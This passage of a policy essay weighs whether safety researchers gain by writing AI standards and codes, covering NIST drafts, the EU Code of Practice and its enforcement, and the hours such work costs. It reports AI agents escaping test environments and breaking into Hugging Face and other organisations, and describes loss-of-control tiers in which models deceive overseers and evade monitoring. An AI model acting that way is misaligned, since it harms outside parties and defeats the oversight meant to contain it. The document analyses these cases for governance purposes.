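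CDT had more success on governance, meaning the policies and practices an organisation follows while building a model. It had objected that the outline gave governance a minimal section while labelling it "out of scope". The July draft gives governance its own field in both templates, and NIST recommends that developers fill it in. It is the only recommended field in the main template for models. Developers must identify the model, but the remaining fields, including those on training and evaluation, are optional. A default profile adds more detailed requirements, though an organisation may choose another if the default does not suit it.

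BSA (2025) asked NIST to protect sensitive proprietary information and to take a tiered approach to transparency. In the draft, NIST advises developers to omit proprietary information from public documents, which it expects to be less comprehensive than what customers or regulators receive. So the companies also got much of what they wanted. Neither organisation can claim sole credit, because others may have made the same requests.

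CDT had a similar experience with NIST's guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. As in the previous case, the agency was more willing to explain the limits of its text than to extend them. CDT commented on the first draft in 2024. Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) thanked the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST responsible, for making the guidance's limited scope more explicit in the second draft, but the guidance still did not help developers prevent bias in their models.

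Civil society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that they had doubts about this kind of consultation, and some thought only full participation would give them meaningful influence. CDT's record partly supports that view. But full participation in a standards committee takes far more work and doesn't guarantee influence either, so it would be fairer to compare influence per hour of work, which nobody has measured.

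Zero drafts are not especially quick. NIST took 16 months to get from announcing the project to its first full draft. The final version will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, and SC 42 must then accept it as a project. If SC 42 took only 18 months, the shortest of the usual ISO timetables, the standard would appear in 2028, about three years after NIST began. NIST hopes that a thorough draft will help committees agree sooner, but no zero draft has yet gone through a committee.

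The project's other draft, on testing and evaluation, is closer to most safety researchers' work. It was still an outline in July 2026. NIST plans for it to provide a general framework rather than focus on specific test methods, so it would have little room for a new test for deception.

### The case for safety institutes

The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that government safety institutes could do much more than comment on drafts. They employ technical experts, already work with one another across borders, and can bring together companies, academics and others in their own countries. Being part of government also gives them credibility that a private laboratory lacks. They do not depend on selling standards, so they could publish theirs free of charge.

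*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that might write safety standards together. It rates each on responsiveness (how fast it could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether a broad range of countries and interests would accept the result) and expertise.

| Who writes the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
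|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the EU and ten allied countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with US allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The allied institutes could move quickly because they are few and fairly like-minded, but China and other excluded countries might reject what they wrote. SC 42 has far more members but typically revises its standards only every five years. The paper suggests that the institutes draft a standard among themselves and then submit it to SC 42.

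These ratings are judgements, and the low one for SC 42's expertise seems too harsh. The paper rates it low because SC 42's members are general standards organisations that rely on what companies and others in their own countries tell them. But the people who write SC 42's texts include engineers from large technology companies who know a good deal about AI. The stronger criticism is that these engineers work for the companies. A national committee could also get expert advice from an institute's staff, who are not company employees.

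The institutes already have some of this influence because they work quickly, and their guidance and benchmarks are often used in place of formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi add that the institutes work more closely with the companies building advanced AI than standards bodies do. These closer ties may help researchers reach developers that ignore ISO, but they also give those developers more chances to influence the guidance.

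Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute write its guidance themselves, so the person who runs a test can also write the advice based on it. According to a 2024 paper, the institute was the international leader in AI safety, but it would need a broader mandate and more staff from the government before it could take on a role in standards. The US institute already had a mandate to work on standards.

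### The US institute under a new government

The US institute has changed its name twice since the paper appeared. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The centre kept producing technical guidance after the first change. Besides its draft on benchmark tests, it worked with another NIST laboratory on *New Report*, which applies statistical models to benchmark results so that evaluators can draw more valid conclusions from them. According to NIST, another report used workshops and a literature review to describe how AI systems are currently monitored after release. The centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and agreed to support testing of AI that federal agencies buy.

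Something like the paper's plan for allied institutes has also begun. In December 2025, the centre hosted members of the international network of institutes in San Diego, along with people from industry and other technical organisations. NIST (2026) reports that the meeting produced a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, which reflected much of the centre's own work, including the draft that the Princeton researchers later commented on. A submission to one agency may therefore influence what several governments do. But a preliminary consensus is still far from being a standard, and NIST added that the centre would use the network to advocate for US interests.

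The centre's other instructions make the joint US and Chinese standards that the paper proposes look less likely. According to NIST (2026), the centre's tasks include publishing evaluations of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and its mission includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The Chinese government is unlikely to see such a body as a neutral partner in building trust.

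The same list shows how easily a government can change guidance. One task is to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Researchers who had persuaded NIST to include those subjects could lose that work without a vote by anyone outside the government. The list does not call for removing catastrophic risks, and it includes new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which some safety researchers want. A researcher's contribution may survive a change of government because the new one happens to share the concern.

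According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

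The centre still publishes some work. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments by 22 February on a new draft from the centre. "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, for example in making a biological weapon. Measuring uplift is a central problem in safety research, so commenting on the draft is probably an outside researcher's best current opportunity to influence US guidance.

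The government does not open every text to comment, though. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised in August a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it, so outsiders cannot send corrections.

These risks matter little to a researcher who already has relevant results, because a submission takes so little work. They matter more to someone considering a year of work on guidance, as Barrett's group did with the framework. That researcher can reduce the risk by also publishing the material independently, as the Berkeley group did. Zero drafts offer another kind of protection, because a later US government could not alone withdraw one that SC 42 had accepted. NIST does not expect to maintain a draft after SC 42 accepts it. But NIST would then be, in its own words, "just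 one voice among many", so a researcher who had persuaded NIST would also have to persuade a committee.

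## Whether the texts change what developers do

A researcher can get a clause into a standard or code without changing what developers do, because developers may ignore the clause or may already have been doing what it requires. The Code's effect is the easiest to check. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026, and at least one large signatory, OpenAI, has published accounts of its safety practices from before and after it signed.

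### Who signed

The Code had about 26 signatories in August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The European Commission now lists 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. At least one small company, Accexible, was on the Commission's list in April 2026 and is no longer on it, but the large developers have all stayed. A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

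Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Newswav, it argued that the Code holds back innovation and that Europe has chosen the wrong approach to AI. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories either. xAI accepted the chapter that safety researchers wrote and rejected the other two. This suggests that the researchers' provisions did not deter companies, though a sceptic could reply that the chapter must then demand very little.

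Signing a code of practice is weak evidence that a company has changed its conduct, because the companies most likely to sign are those with the least to change.

The Code's wording also matters for companies that did not sign. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, believes the AI Office now expects a provider either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way. If so, officials will hold Meta, which did not sign, to much the same text. For signatories, the European Commission has said it will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. The drafters' choices therefore matter more, because the Code is stricter than the Act in places. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act contains little about the malicious use of AI agents,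 while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, since 2023. On 28 May 2026, about two months before enforcement began, it also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document serves both as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires and as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires from developers of the most capable models. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to serious risks. The company therefore already had the core of what the Code requires, so this cannot be attributed to the Code.

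The clearest difference is in the list of risks. OpenAI quietly dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The Code makes harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and the new document includes it. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI presented the document as a response to the Californian law, but that law probably doesn't explain this addition, because manipulation isn't among its categories of catastrophic risk. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists those categories as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes that a model commits autonomously, and loss of control.

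The addition is thin, though. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing for manipulation beforehand. The full framework may contain more than the public summary. The public evidence suggests that the Code changed what OpenAI wrote, but it is unclear whether it changed what its staff do.

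OpenAI also uses the Code's wording to define loss of control. The lowest of its three tiers is for models that deceive people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In the middle tier, a model can reliably avoid detection, even when overseers read its written reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory too, except the part on AI that improves itself.

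The drafters' definition therefore appeared in a leading developer's published policy in under eleven months. But a company gives up almost nothing by copying a definition. If OpenAI one day delays or restricts a model because it has reached one of the tiers, the tiers will have changed the company's conduct.

OpenAI gave a broader account of its compliance in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began. The document lists extensive testing before release, reports published with major models, and outside experts who probe the models through OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. OpenAI says it has done all this "for years". These practices did start before the Code, though a company addressing its regulator has an obvious reason to stress how long it has behaved well.

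It is unclear whether the Code made developers' safety practices more thorough, especially the outside testing that the drafters and the companies argued over. Researchers could find out by comparing the reports that developers released alongside their models before and after August 2025. They would count the outside evaluators and the days each one had, and note whether the evaluators could test a version of the model without the usual safety restrictions.

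### The breach that OpenAI reported

OpenAI's report of a security incident to the AI Office, a regulator, is the best candidate for an action that the rules produced. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

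The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but lawmakers wrote its definition of the term before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. On that reading, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

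Measure 9.3 of the Code fills the gap by committing signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model directly or indirectly led to it. The European Commission's guidelines contain similar wording, so the Code may not have been decisive.

California is a useful comparison because OpenAI is subject to both sets of rules. SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The category for catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company will often fall outside all four. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena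 (2026) used the Hugging Face breach to argue for better reporting requirements. California's government has since ordered officials to recommend a definition that would cover such cases.

A clause about cybersecurity breaches can determine whether a developer has to report an attack like this one, but it is harder to show that it determined what OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part five days later. A company in that position might have informed the AI Office even if it had no duty to.

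OpenAI has been less forthcoming about incidents that attracted less attention. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report of the incident. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

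Neither case was as grave as the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI may have been within its rights. But both show how much depends on the word "serious", which the Code leaves the developer to interpret first. A researcher who got a precise threshold into the next edition, such as any case in which a model gets past the controls meant to contain it, would probably change what developers report. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a similar threshold for California, arguing that a developer can observe such an event without judging how dangerous it was.

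### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about them. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers secure their models, including against theft by humans or by AI
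- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3% of annual turnover.

All three safety topics correspond to parts of the Code that safety researchers drafted. The question about an AI stealing a model closely resembles the Code's passages on models as insider threats. Companies now have to answer such questions, which is a modest change in conduct.

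On 11 September a Commission spokesperson told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October it had sent requests about the summer's incidents to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the answers ever become public, they would be better evidence than anything the companies have published so far.

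In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Four months in, there is no public record of a fine or a recall under these rules, so nobody can yet tell how much the threat of either deters developers.

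The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Another OpenAI model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale while the incident was under way, which gives the Commission a stronger case. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the breaches as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Code is weakest for internal testing, where some of the most alarming behaviour has first appeared, and redrafting the Code could not fix this because the limit is in the Act.

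Verification is another weakness. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry about the Act's reliance on self-regulation and the resources for its enforcement, though two of the three work at The Future Society, so their view is not entirely independent. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs of the safety chapter had asked for when they published it.

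### Standards for duties that do not apply yet

There is almost no evidence on whether European standards change what developers do. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act postponed the duties on high-risk systems such as recruitment software to 2 December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the delay in preparing the standards was one reason for the postponement. By helping to give companies extra time, that delay has affected them more than the one finished standard has.

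The postponement reduces the value of the work but does not eliminate it. If the first edition of EN 18286 stays in use for five years from October 2026, no company will have a high-risk duty that the standard could help it meet for more than a fifth of that time. Makers of regulated products will have none for more than a third. Some companies will start early because their systems take years to build or because customers ask them to. Researchers should also allow for the possibility that lawmakers could postpone the duties again.

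On the other hand, the postponement gives researchers time to improve the remaining drafts before anyone has to rely on them. It also makes delay more harmful. An expert who holds up a weak draft for six months may get a better standard, but may also give lawmakers another reason to wait, which would leave the people the Act protects without that protection for longer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how weak the draft is.

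None of this affects the most capable models as such. As of October 2026, the Commission still has not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it refers their developers to the Code.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and California's law

There is little evidence on voluntary use of ISO/IEC 42001 beyond the view of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees that the companies using it are exceptions. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, among other sources, have "informed" its approach, a claim nobody can check. Its claim about information security is stronger, because an auditor can check whether a company meets a standard's requirements. OpenAI describes its security programme as aligned with ISO 27001 and three related standards and supported by outside audit reports.

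Even a certificate would reveal little about the risks that concern most safety researchers. Because the standard is about management, a company could fully meet it with weak tests for dangerous capabilities, as long as it ran them in an orderly way.

Laws outside Europe can give such documents more reach. According to Enterprise DNA, California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations to publish a framework every year that outlines, among other things, their alignment with recognised standards such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Improving either document may therefore influence what developers have to explain in California.

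But a duty to explain does not require compliance, and it may produce nothing more than OpenAI's sentence about ISO 42001 and NIST. The law extends the Code's reach in a more practical way, because OpenAI chose to write one document for both regimes. Californian officials now receive a framework that covers manipulation, a risk included in the Code that their own law does not seem to require developers to address.

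### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can cite the Californian legislature's finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The finding is reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that pairs legal rules with real cases. OpenAI describes its own history in the same way. Safety researchers may therefore have spent months turning the leading companies' existing practices into rules, which is roughly what Cihon expected in 2022.

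But the lawmakers also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The dataset's example is Mistral, which published only minimal details of safety testing with its Mixtral models in 2023 and 2024. Mistral has since signed the Code. Comparing its documents from before and after it signed would show more about whether the Code changes conduct than comparing OpenAI's, because Mistral had more to improve. However, the Code's safety chapter applies to Mistral only if it has a model that poses systemic risk.

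The sceptics' argument also assumes that leading developers will keep doing what they do now. OpenAI removed manipulation from its framework when no rule prevented it, then covered it again, though sketchily, after signing a code that required this. A company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a signatory that drops one required by the Code must justify this to an office that can fine it. A clause that merely records good practice may therefore have no effect for years and then matter a great deal if competition tempts the leaders to cut back. Comparing the leaders' conduct before and after they signed would miss this benefit, because it lies in preventing cuts.

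## What the work costs in time and research

A clause that changes what developers do may still not be worth writing if the researcher gave up research to write it that would have reduced the risk more. Very few people have published figures for the hours involved, but the hours can be estimated, and they are the least uncertain part of the comparison.

### Hours on a committee

One expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi contrasted people "spending 80 hours a week in standardisation", paid by large technology companies, with civil society experts who struggle to find five. The 80 hours is probably an exaggeration, since it is twice a normal working week. The five-hour figure is also only one person's impression, but it is more useful here because most safety researchers on a committee have another job.

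An expert who gives five hours a week to a standard for 18 months, the shortest of ISO's usual timetables, works 390 hours on it, a little over a fifth of a 1,760-hour working year (44 weeks of 40 hours). The total rises to 520 hours over 24 months and 780 over 36. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years to go from request to legal effect, and an expert who gave it five hours a week throughout would have worked about 890 hours, or half a working year. These totals assume an even load and no weeks off, whereas committee work bunches around meetings and comment deadlines.

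This looks worse if, as estimated, a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. A researcher who joined an 18-month project on its first day would feel comfortable only at about the time it ended, and on a 36-month project, half of the 780 hours would go on learning. But nobody has to learn the procedures twice, so a much larger share of the time spent on a second standard is useful. A researcher who leaves after one project gets the least use from what they learned. Researchers can also be useful before they feel comfortable. The StandICT.eu fellow got a definition into a group's minutes ten days after receiving access to its documents.

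### Hours on the Code

In its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* (2024), the European AI Office told candidates for chair and vice-chair that they would need to be free for "weekly time commitments and intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025. It did not say how many hours this would take, and none of the thirteen people it appointed appears to have published a count.

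The work also overran. The drafters had signed up for about 30 weeks, from the opening plenary to the end of April, but the final text came out after about 40. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* attributes the delay mainly to the coordination needed between the drafters, the AI Office and other Commission departments. Assuming 10 to 20 hours a week, a drafter would have spent 400 to 800 hours in total, including 100 to 200 in the ten extra weeks.

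The drafters had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions on the first draft. Anyone who spent ten minutes on each would have needed 59 hours, or nearly 20 a week, before starting any rewriting. They probably divided the reading, but they also had to brief the AI Board and members of the European Parliament in the same weeks.

Alexander Peukert's log of meetings, published by Goethe University Frankfurt, has 34 entries between 8 November 2024 and 27 June 2025, including conference talks, or about one a week. Twelve of them fall in the six weeks from 16 January, when companies and other groups wanted to discuss the second draft. At an assumed two hours each, including preparation, all 34 would have taken 68 hours. The log leaves out most of the work, including the plenaries, the Commission's workshops and the drafting itself. Peukert worked on copyright, and a chair on the safety side may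 have had more or fewer requests for meetings.

Twenty hours a week therefore looks realistic for the weeks before a draft was due, and ten for quieter periods. The table compares these hours with those for other ways of taking part. The five-hour figure comes from the interviewee, and all the other weekly hours in the table are assumptions.

| Way of taking part | Assumed load | Hours | Share of a working year |
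|---|---|---|---|
| One comment on a draft | two days | 16 | 1% |
| Ordinary participant in the Code | 12 hours in each of three rounds | 36 | 2% |
| Working group member, 18 months | 5 hours a week | 390 | 22% |
| Working group member, 36 months | 5 hours a week | 780 | 44% |
| Code chair or vice-chair, lighter load | 10 hours a week for 40 weeks | 400 | 23% |
| Code chair or vice-chair, heavier load | 20 hours a week for 40 weeks | 800 | 45% |

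On these assumptions, the nine people who led the work on the Safety and Security chapter spent a combined 3,600 to 7,200 hours on it, or two to four working years. That is little time for a text that the largest Western developers except Meta have signed. The commenters may well have spent more in total. If each of the roughly 1,600 written submissions took ten hours, they add up to 16,000 hours, or about nine working years, although most commenters were not safety researchers.

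### Who pays for the hours

The AI Office paid neither the chairs nor the other participants. For the Office's next code, on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission (2025) expected drafting to take about ten months from October 2025, again under appointed chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* notes that participation was again unpaid. Members of the AI Act's advisory forum, which advises on standardisation among other things, serve for two years and are also unpaid, according to ECTP, a construction industry network.

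The European Commission did not pay the researchers who wrote the Code, but it is willing to pay researchers to help enforce it. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 places, each for 24 months, and its members help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) promised to pay members for tasks they take on as rapporteur or contributor at the AI Office's request, and to reimburse their travel. The panel's work is also closer to ordinary research than writing the Code was. Members help develop benchmarks and other methods of evaluating models, and the expertise the Commission asked for includes deceptive behaviour, self-replication and loss of control.

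"Unpaid" means only that the AI Office did not pay. A chair with a university post was presumably still drawing a salary, so the university bore much of the cost. At an assumed €60 an hour for salary and overheads, 400 to 800 hours would have cost €24,000 to €48,000 per person.

Members of standards committees may have to spend money as well as time, since national bodies usually charge a fee and some meetings involve travel. Germany's government research institutes let staff do the work in working hours as part of their job, and pay for the travel. Other German researchers have had to pay for it themselves. Roberts and Ziosi report that several interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South, and that there are few examples of such funding. StandICT.eu's fellowships are one example.

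Grants would make it easier for researchers to take part in committees. But the field would still lose the hours they spend there, unless the grants also paid for someone to carry on their research in the meantime.

### A formula for the comparison

The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Standards work is the better use of a researcher's time if

*p × s × r + b > h × v*

where

- *p* is the chance that the researcher changes a provision that would otherwise have stayed as it was
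- *s* is the share of developers that the provision reaches, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones
- *r* is how much the provision would reduce risk if it reached all of them, compared with what they would have done anyway
- *b* is the value of any research that comes out of the work
- *h* is the number of hours it takes
- *v* is the value of an hour of the research given up.

Both sides have to be measured in the same unit, and hours of research is the easiest. For the researcher to break even, a provision would have to be worth (*h* − *b*) / (*p* × *s*) hours of research. The three cases below use invented values for *p* and *s* and assume no by-products.

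| Case | Hours | Chance of changing a provision | Share of developers reached | Break-even value of the provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member, 18 months | 390 | 10% | 50% | 7,800 research hours |
| Code chair, heavier load | 800 | 50% | 80% | 2,000 research hours |
| One comment on a draft | 16 | 2% | 50% | 1,600 research hours |

To justify the time spent, the working group member needs a provision worth almost four and a half years of research. The chair spends twice as many hours but needs a provision worth only a little more than a year. The comment is the best use of time, even though it fails 49 times out of 50, because it takes so few hours.

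Different values would change the order. The hours are probably known to within a factor of two or three, but the chance of changing a provision could plausibly be 1% for one researcher and 50% for another. Lowering that chance from 10% to 1% raises the committee member's threshold from 7,800 hours to 78,000, so the difference between four and eight hours of committee work a week is unlikely to decide whether the work is worthwhile. The share of developers, *s*, can decide it alone. If a researcher cares only about frontier models and the standard does not apply to them, *s* is zero, and the work can be worthwhile only for its by-products, however little time it takes.

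Nobody has measured *r* or *v*, and they tend to rise and fall together. Someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will put a high value on both clauses and research that make a catastrophe less likely. Being very worried about AI is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer either standards work or research. The choice depends on the ratio between *r* and *v*, which depends on whether the field is shorter of good methods or of people who can get existing methods adopted. Cihon's supporters and the sceptics have long disagreed about which is scarcer.

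The other terms are easier to study. The share of proposals that reach the final text would set a rough upper limit on *p*, and lists of signatories give a rough idea of *s*. The easiest term to measure is *h*, since the Code's thirteen drafters could estimate their hours from their own calendars, and a total would not reveal who argued for what.

The formula also simplifies in ways that could favour either side. It gives every hour the same value, but five hours taken from evenings or university administration displace little research, while five hours of scattered meetings may disrupt more than five hours of concentrated work. A researcher will also usually propose several changes, each with its own chance of success.

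### Does the work compete with research?

The evidence on whether scientists who write standards do less science comes from outside AI, much of it from Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. Among more than 600 researchers there, those who published more in high-quality scientific journals were less likely to sit on standards committees, while those who published more technical papers for industry were more likely to.

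The cause of this apparent trade-off is unclear. Committee work may leave researchers less time for scientific papers, or researchers who care less about such papers may be more willing to join committees. Researchers with higher academic qualifications were also more likely to take part, so the committees did not simply attract the less accomplished.

Blind, Pohlisch and Zi (2018), in *Publishing, patenting, and standardization*, surveyed 129 researchers at the same institute about their motives. Publishing was a baseline activity, and they patented in the hope of commercial use. They worked on standards mainly because they found it worthwhile or interesting in itself. People who enjoy standards work may do part of it in time they would never have spent on research. But they may also stay on a committee long after it has stopped being a good use of their time, since they were not doing it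 for results that anyone else could see.

For companies, the link between publishing research and developing standards seems to be weak. Blind, Krieger and Pellens analysed survey data on firms that innovate and found that 26% of them published scientific papers, took out patents or helped to develop standards. Of these, 22% combined at least two of the three. Patenting was a substitute both for publishing and for developing standards, meaning that doing one lowered the benefit of doing the other, but publishing and developing standards were not significantly linked. However, a firm can assign research and standards work to different employees, which an individual researcher cannot do.

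The best comparison of individuals is by Tomokiyo, Nishimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* They studied experts who worked on the World Health Organization's 2021 guideline on air quality, which took from 2016 to 2021 to write. For each of 101 experts, they used the text of earlier papers to find the 20 outsiders with the most similar research topics, then picked the one whose publications, academic citations and citations in international organisations' documents up to 2015 were the closest match.

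The two groups had similar citation counts in 2015. The guideline's experts were then cited more, significantly so from 2020 in policy documents and from 2022 in academic papers. They also published 22% more papers. Tomokiyo and colleagues' counts for 2016 to 2021 add up to 5,894 for the guideline's experts and 4,825 for the comparison group. Only the papers the experts wrote with other members of their group received more early citations than the comparison group's papers.

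This is some evidence against the idea that each hour of policy work takes an hour away from research. It is weaker evidence that the work helped. Researchers whose careers were about to advance quickly may have been more likely to be invited, and matching them on their record up to 2015 would not account for that. Some of the experts were also there to carry out systematic reviews, which scientists can publish as papers. Debating the wording of a standard, such as whether a clause should use "shall" or "should", does not produce papers. Finally, citations measure a researcher's standing rather than progress on the problem, which is what *b* in the formula is supposed to measure.

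Research may be less likely to reach the rules if researchers leave that step to others, as the sceptics plan to. Tomokiyo and colleagues also found that the guideline's own experts had written 101 (55%) of the 183 academic papers it cited. Only three papers came from people with no connection to the experts through shared co-authors. The pattern seems similar at ISO. Interviews with 27 researchers in Germany whose papers appear in the reference lists of ISO standards suggest that fewer than one paper in ten gets there without an author taking part in standards work. The exceptions tend to be by very well-known scientists.

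Committees invite the people who have written the important papers, so some of this would happen even if nobody promoted their own work. Only about a quarter of ISO standards cite any scientific papers, so a missing reference does not prove that a committee ignored the research. Still, a committee may miss a good test for dangerous capabilities even after it is published. In that case, the researcher could add more to the value of the research by spending a few hours with the committee than by spending them extending it.

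### Research that comes out of the work

Some of the time spent on standards and codes produces work that researchers can use elsewhere. Within months of the Code's publication, Peukert had finished a first academic article on it. In October 2024 the AI Standards Lab published a catalogue of sources of AI risk and measures for managing them. Anyone can use a public catalogue, including people writing company policies or national guidance, whereas the committee's confidentiality rules keep contributions to a working group private.

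The Code has also raised new research questions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under the Code, a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the management works. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

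The report interprets the commitment as a lawyer would, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. The named author is a Commission department, so it is unclear whether anyone who drafted the Code worked on the report.

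A checklist like this could well make the Code more effective, but it won't help anyone detect a deceptive model. How much a by-product should count depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. Suppose the working group member in the earlier example also produces a catalogue that would have been worth 150 hours of research time even without the committee. The net research time the work takes then falls from 390 hours to 240, and the break-even value of the provision falls from 7,800 hours to 4,800. If nobody would have wanted the catalogue without the committee, the net time stays at 390 hours.

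Confidentiality further reduces the research by-products of this work. The Code's drafters watched the leading developers bargain over safety rules, which few researchers ever see, but they can't publish a study of it until 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

Academic credit is a smaller problem. Standards do not list their authors, and the German interviewees commonly felt that colleagues gave the work little recognition. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies credit academic contributions in a way similar to citations. This would reduce the disadvantage to a young researcher's career, but the field would still give up the same amount of research.

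### Chan's nine projects

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, then at ARC Evals (the evaluation group now called METR), listed nine projects to pursue if not working on safety standards. These standards were precautions for AI laboratories, not documents from a recognised standards body. Even so, the list is a rare record of what this kind of work displaced.

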